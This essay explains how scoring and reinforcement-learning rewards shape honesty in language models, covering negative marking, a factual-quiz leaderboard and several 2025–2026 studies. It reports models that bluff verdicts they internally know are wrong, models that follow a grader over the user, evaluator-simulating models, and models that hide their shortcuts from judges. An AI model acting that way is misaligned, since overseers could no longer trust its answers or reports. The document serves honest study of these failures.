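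The simplest remedy is negative marking. With one point off for a wrong answer, the guess at the birthday earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

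Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, which fits Carse's condition that players know the rules beforehand. Stating it also makes the choice of threshold less contentious. A secret penalty for wrong answers can be disputed as unfair to either cautious or bold models, whereas a model that knows the penalty can adjust when it answers and so be the best at every threshold. Some examinations have long used negative marking, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt it, because adding one more test for hallucination would leave the other tests rewarding guesses.

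Their argument establishes what the scores reward, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from the scores. Some evidence suggests that later training can make models more overconfident. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

### A leaderboard with negative marking

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a factual quiz for language models, in November 2025. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention earns nothing, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. At launch, all but three of the models the company had tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have come fourth.

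In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the quiz. It removed questions that were too easy or already published, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions. Models scored 2 points lower on it on average, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores directly with the old ones. These changes are sensible precautions against contestants who study the answer key, because they leave fewer errors in the key and make it harder to see.

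The company also published a new sample of questions. When the revised version launched, 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a model later does much better on the published questions, its developers have probably trained it on them.

In the latest scores on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 is first with a net score of 67 out of 100, compared with 48 for October's leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 also has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong and abstained or answered only partly on the other 9%. It therefore leads because it knows a lot. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time (12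 out of 21).

Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, with 8%. Its name suggests it is a tiny model, and a model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. The MASK honesty score had the same weakness.

The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the net score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, so a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one of the 9 questions in every 100 that it left open. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.1 points to the Index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20), because the same 12 wrong answers would be divided by fewer questions it hadn't got right.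 That would subtract 0.14 points, so the model would score slightly higher by withholding the answer. An effect this small is unlikely to influence anyone, but it shows how easily a reasonable formula can reward the wrong thing. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always adds to it.

### When nobody can check the bluff

Negative marking works only if the organiser can tell that an answer is wrong. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study tasks in which a computer can check only one of two possible verdicts. In one task, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it has to give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, which a computer can check by running the program. But no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct, because it may still fail on some other input. The model therefore earns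 *b* for saying "correct", whether or not that is true, *r* for saying "buggy" with a counterexample that works, and nothing for saying "buggy" with one that doesn't.

When the program has a bug, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples. Honesty therefore pays better when

*pr*/*b* > 1.

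One of the models began with a success rate of 73.5%. If both verdicts earn one point, the model gets 1 point for bluffing and an average of 0.735 for an honest attempt. An honest attempt scores at least as well as bluffing, on average, only if *r* is at least 1.36 times *b*.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tried seven combinations of model and task, and used each model's success rate before training to predict whether it would stay honest. They measured honesty as the share of items on which the model gave the honest verdict when it could have bluffed, such as the share of buggy programs it called buggy. They counted honesty at or below 20% as a collapse, and no run that started with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. In runs that started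 well below 1, the honest verdict usually almost disappeared.

Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on whether improving earned the model more reward. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The model can show that the conclusion follows by giving a proof, or that it doesn't by listing everything that does. To imitate the programming task, they gave a reward of *b* for answering "it follows" even without a valid proof.

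They then compared two ways of rewarding the honest verdict. Under the checker, the model received a reward of *r* only if its list was valid. Under the lottery, it received *r* at random, with a probability equal to its success rate before training, regardless of the list. The average reward was the same under both at the start.

| Starting *pr*/*b* | Puzzles | Under the checker | Under the lottery |
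|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Harder | Three runs ended 20–47% honest | Three runs ended at 0–0.2% |
| 0.93 | Easier | One of two runs stayed honest | The only run collapsed |
| 0.95 | Easier | Four runs ended 68–85% honest | Four runs collapsed |
| 1.07 | Easier | Both runs stayed honest | The only run stayed honest |

The checker rewards only valid lists, so training made the model better at producing them. In the runs where *pr*/*b* started at 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. It recovered as the success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised *pr*/*b* to about 1.07. In the race the title refers to, the model has to get good enough at honest attempts before bluffs replace them. The lottery doesn't reward the model for getting better. When *pr*/*b* started at 0.80, honesty collapsed even under the checker.

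The two rewards give a contestant exactly the same incentives on the first day but lead to opposite results. An organiser who calculates only the initial reward for honesty can miss this difference.

### Paying too much for honesty

Raising *r* may not keep a model honest throughout training, because the model also trains on programs that really are correct, and training on one kind of program affects its verdicts on the other. At first, the correct programs make it answer "correct" more often in general, so runs that start just above the threshold can become less honest before they improve. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honesty fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

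In one run, Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training. The dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model was labelling every correct program as buggy, although it had recognised 80% of them before training.

A very high reward does similar damage. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements made before training that the push towards "buggy" would spread to correct programs above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct programs about as well after training as before. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%, while catching 93% and 87% of buggy ones. Calling a correct program buggy was never rewarded, since no counterexample could work. An organiser who looked only at how many bugs the models caught would have thought the higher reward was a success.

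Bottman and Oblomkov looked at the internal activity of collapsed models to find out whether they had lost the ability to solve the puzzles or still had it but gave answers that didn't reflect it. Before the reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from this activity whether a conclusion followed. They then applied it to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle where the conclusion followed and one where it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the difference, even though they gave the same verdict on both puzzles.

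This is good evidence of bluffing, but the probe would make a poor lie detector as it stands. All the readings had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe classified as true 55% to 98% of the conclusions that didn't follow. An organiser would need some puzzles with known answers to correct the cutoff.

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 4 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and many results come from a single run. The comparison of *pr* with *b* seems likely to apply more widely, because it depends only on which option scores higher. The exact ceiling depends on how strongly training on one kind of item affects the other, which will vary between models.

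### Predicting the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that training models only on questions that someone can mark without error can't guarantee honesty on other questions.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge whether programs are correct, and an engineer marks its verdicts. The training programs are simple enough for the engineer to mark every verdict correctly. An honest model reports what it believes about each program, while what they call an evaluation simulator reports what it expects the engineer to believe. On the training programs, the two models give the same answers and so get the same rewards. Their answers differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

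Suppose both models then judge 100 such programs, each with a bug that both models can find, and the engineer misses 30 of the bugs. The honest model calls all 100 programs buggy, and the engineer marks 30 of its verdicts wrong. The simulator calls those 30 programs correct and the other 70 buggy, so it gets full marks. The simulator is like the quiz contestant who worked out the card, except that the card had no errors in training.

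The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. The evaluator always gives the right verdict in training, but would give a wrong one in some situation outside it.
2. Developers reward the model only for its behaviour, according to the evaluator's best guess.
3. The training method has no preference among models that do as well as possible in training.

Training may then produce the simulator instead of an honest model, because both are optimal in training and nothing in the method favours either one.

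The third assumption is the easiest to question. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones, and saying what one believes may be simpler than predicting an engineer. But training could also favour predicting the engineer, especially if the model has read a great deal about what engineers believe. The theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, though the shifted probe suggests that this won't be easy.

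Friedl and colleagues simplify the problem in ways that mostly help the developers. They assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, that the model makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that every question has one clear meaning. Without these assumptions, honesty would probably be harder to guarantee.

The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every model that adapts optimally to any change in its circumstances will then be a simulator. For example, if developers reward a weather model for matching a station whose anemometer is stuck at zero, the model scores best by reporting "no wind" even when it has detected a gale. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm because the model can't exploit them.

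### When rewarding truth is enough

Friedl and colleagues also have a positive result about models that know enough. They illustrate it with football referees judging offside. One referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time, so an honest call is occasionally false because the information was wrong. Another has assistants who are always right but ignores them, wrongly suspecting them of taking bribes, so honest calls are sometimes false because the referee misunderstands the situation.

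If neither problem arises, a policy of giving honest answers is the same as a policy of giving true ones. When the information a model observes is enough to identify the right answer, its best guess is always true above some level of capability. The proof covers almost all environments in which the best answers depend on how the world is and the model's answers don't affect the thing it is asked about. A model that predicts bank failures could break the last condition, because its forecast might start a run on a bank.

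For such models, rewarding true answers is the same as rewarding honest ones. Rewarding true answers also encourages less capable models to be honest. If a referee earns a bonus for every call that a perfect video review later confirms, the referee should always call what seems most likely, even if that is sometimes wrong.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns questions where truth isn't rewarded. Rewarding truth makes honesty the best policy only on the questions where the reward applies. Proper scoring rules have the same limit, but Friedl and colleagues want a model that stays honest when nobody is scoring it. A tournament with known outcomes doesn't need such a model, but a company does if it uses the tournament to choose a model and then asks it questions that nobody can check.

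### Models that follow the grader

The theorem leaves open whether real training produces models that aim at the evaluator's verdict. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found some evidence that it can. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader prefers. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and another learned the opposite, so any difference in how the copies then behave must come from what they believe about the grader.

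Højmark and colleagues used this method on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. When the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, the models tended to follow the grader. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew during the run. They also trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its rewards, and found that this made it follow the grader more.

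In one example, a user asks o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about this explicitly and decides to ignore the user's request. Højmark and colleagues picked such examples for effect, so they don't show how often this happens. The released o3 also had safety training, which may have changed this behaviour.

This is closer to value capture than to ordinary gaming. A person who studies the quiz card to win the prize can go back to caring about the truth the next day, but if training teaches a model to look for whatever the grader rewards, the model may keep doing so after the contest ends.

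### Rewarding doubt

One reply is to reward models for stating how sure they are. Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by giving a model one point for a right answer and subtracting a Brier penalty for its stated confidence. Suppose the model has probability *p* of being right and reports *q*. Its expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

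The model maximises its average score by reporting its true chance of being right, *q* = *p*, which scores *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average if the model reports 20% confidence, and −0.6 if it reports certainty. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward made it much better without reducing accuracy.

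With the logarithmic score, the 20% guess would earn 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, even if the model reported its confidence honestly. The model could get 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Both scoring rules are proper, but adding the logarithmic score to a point for accuracy can give a model a reason to be wrong on purpose.

Rewarding "I don't know" can also go wrong if developers use it in training. Bottman and Oblomkov tried negative marking on a small model that got about 70% of school mathematics problems right. By their formula, a model with this success rate should keep answering if the penalty for an error is below 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 9, which Kalai and colleagues suggest for a 90% threshold, the model ended both runs declining almost every problem, though it presumably knew many of the answers. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, perhaps because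 it became more accurate during training. Bottman and Oblomkov report that Mohamadi and colleagues also saw too many abstentions for a while under one penalty, and only abstentions under a harsher one.

None of this counts against negative marking in a test, where the penalty doesn't change the contestant. In training, it may be better to begin gently. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded valid honest attempts generously until the model got better at them, then cut the reward. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained without the generous start at the same final reward. They also mention including questions that have no answer as a remedy. Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models less willing to decline unanswerable mathematics problems, and that adding such problems to training,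 with a reward for declining them, restored that willingness.

### Rewarding admissions of error

Developers can also reward a model separately for admitting how it earned its score. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model wrote a report on whether it had followed its instructions, and a judge rewarded the report only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut didn't reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

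This result is promising because saying what one did is often easier than doing the task properly. A quiz organiser could do the same by letting contestants keep their points and giving them a bonus for pointing out errors on the card. But a judge still has to decide whether each admission is honest. If the judge can't recognise some kinds of misbehaviour, Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to the confessions too, and training may produce a model that admits only what the judge is likely to notice.
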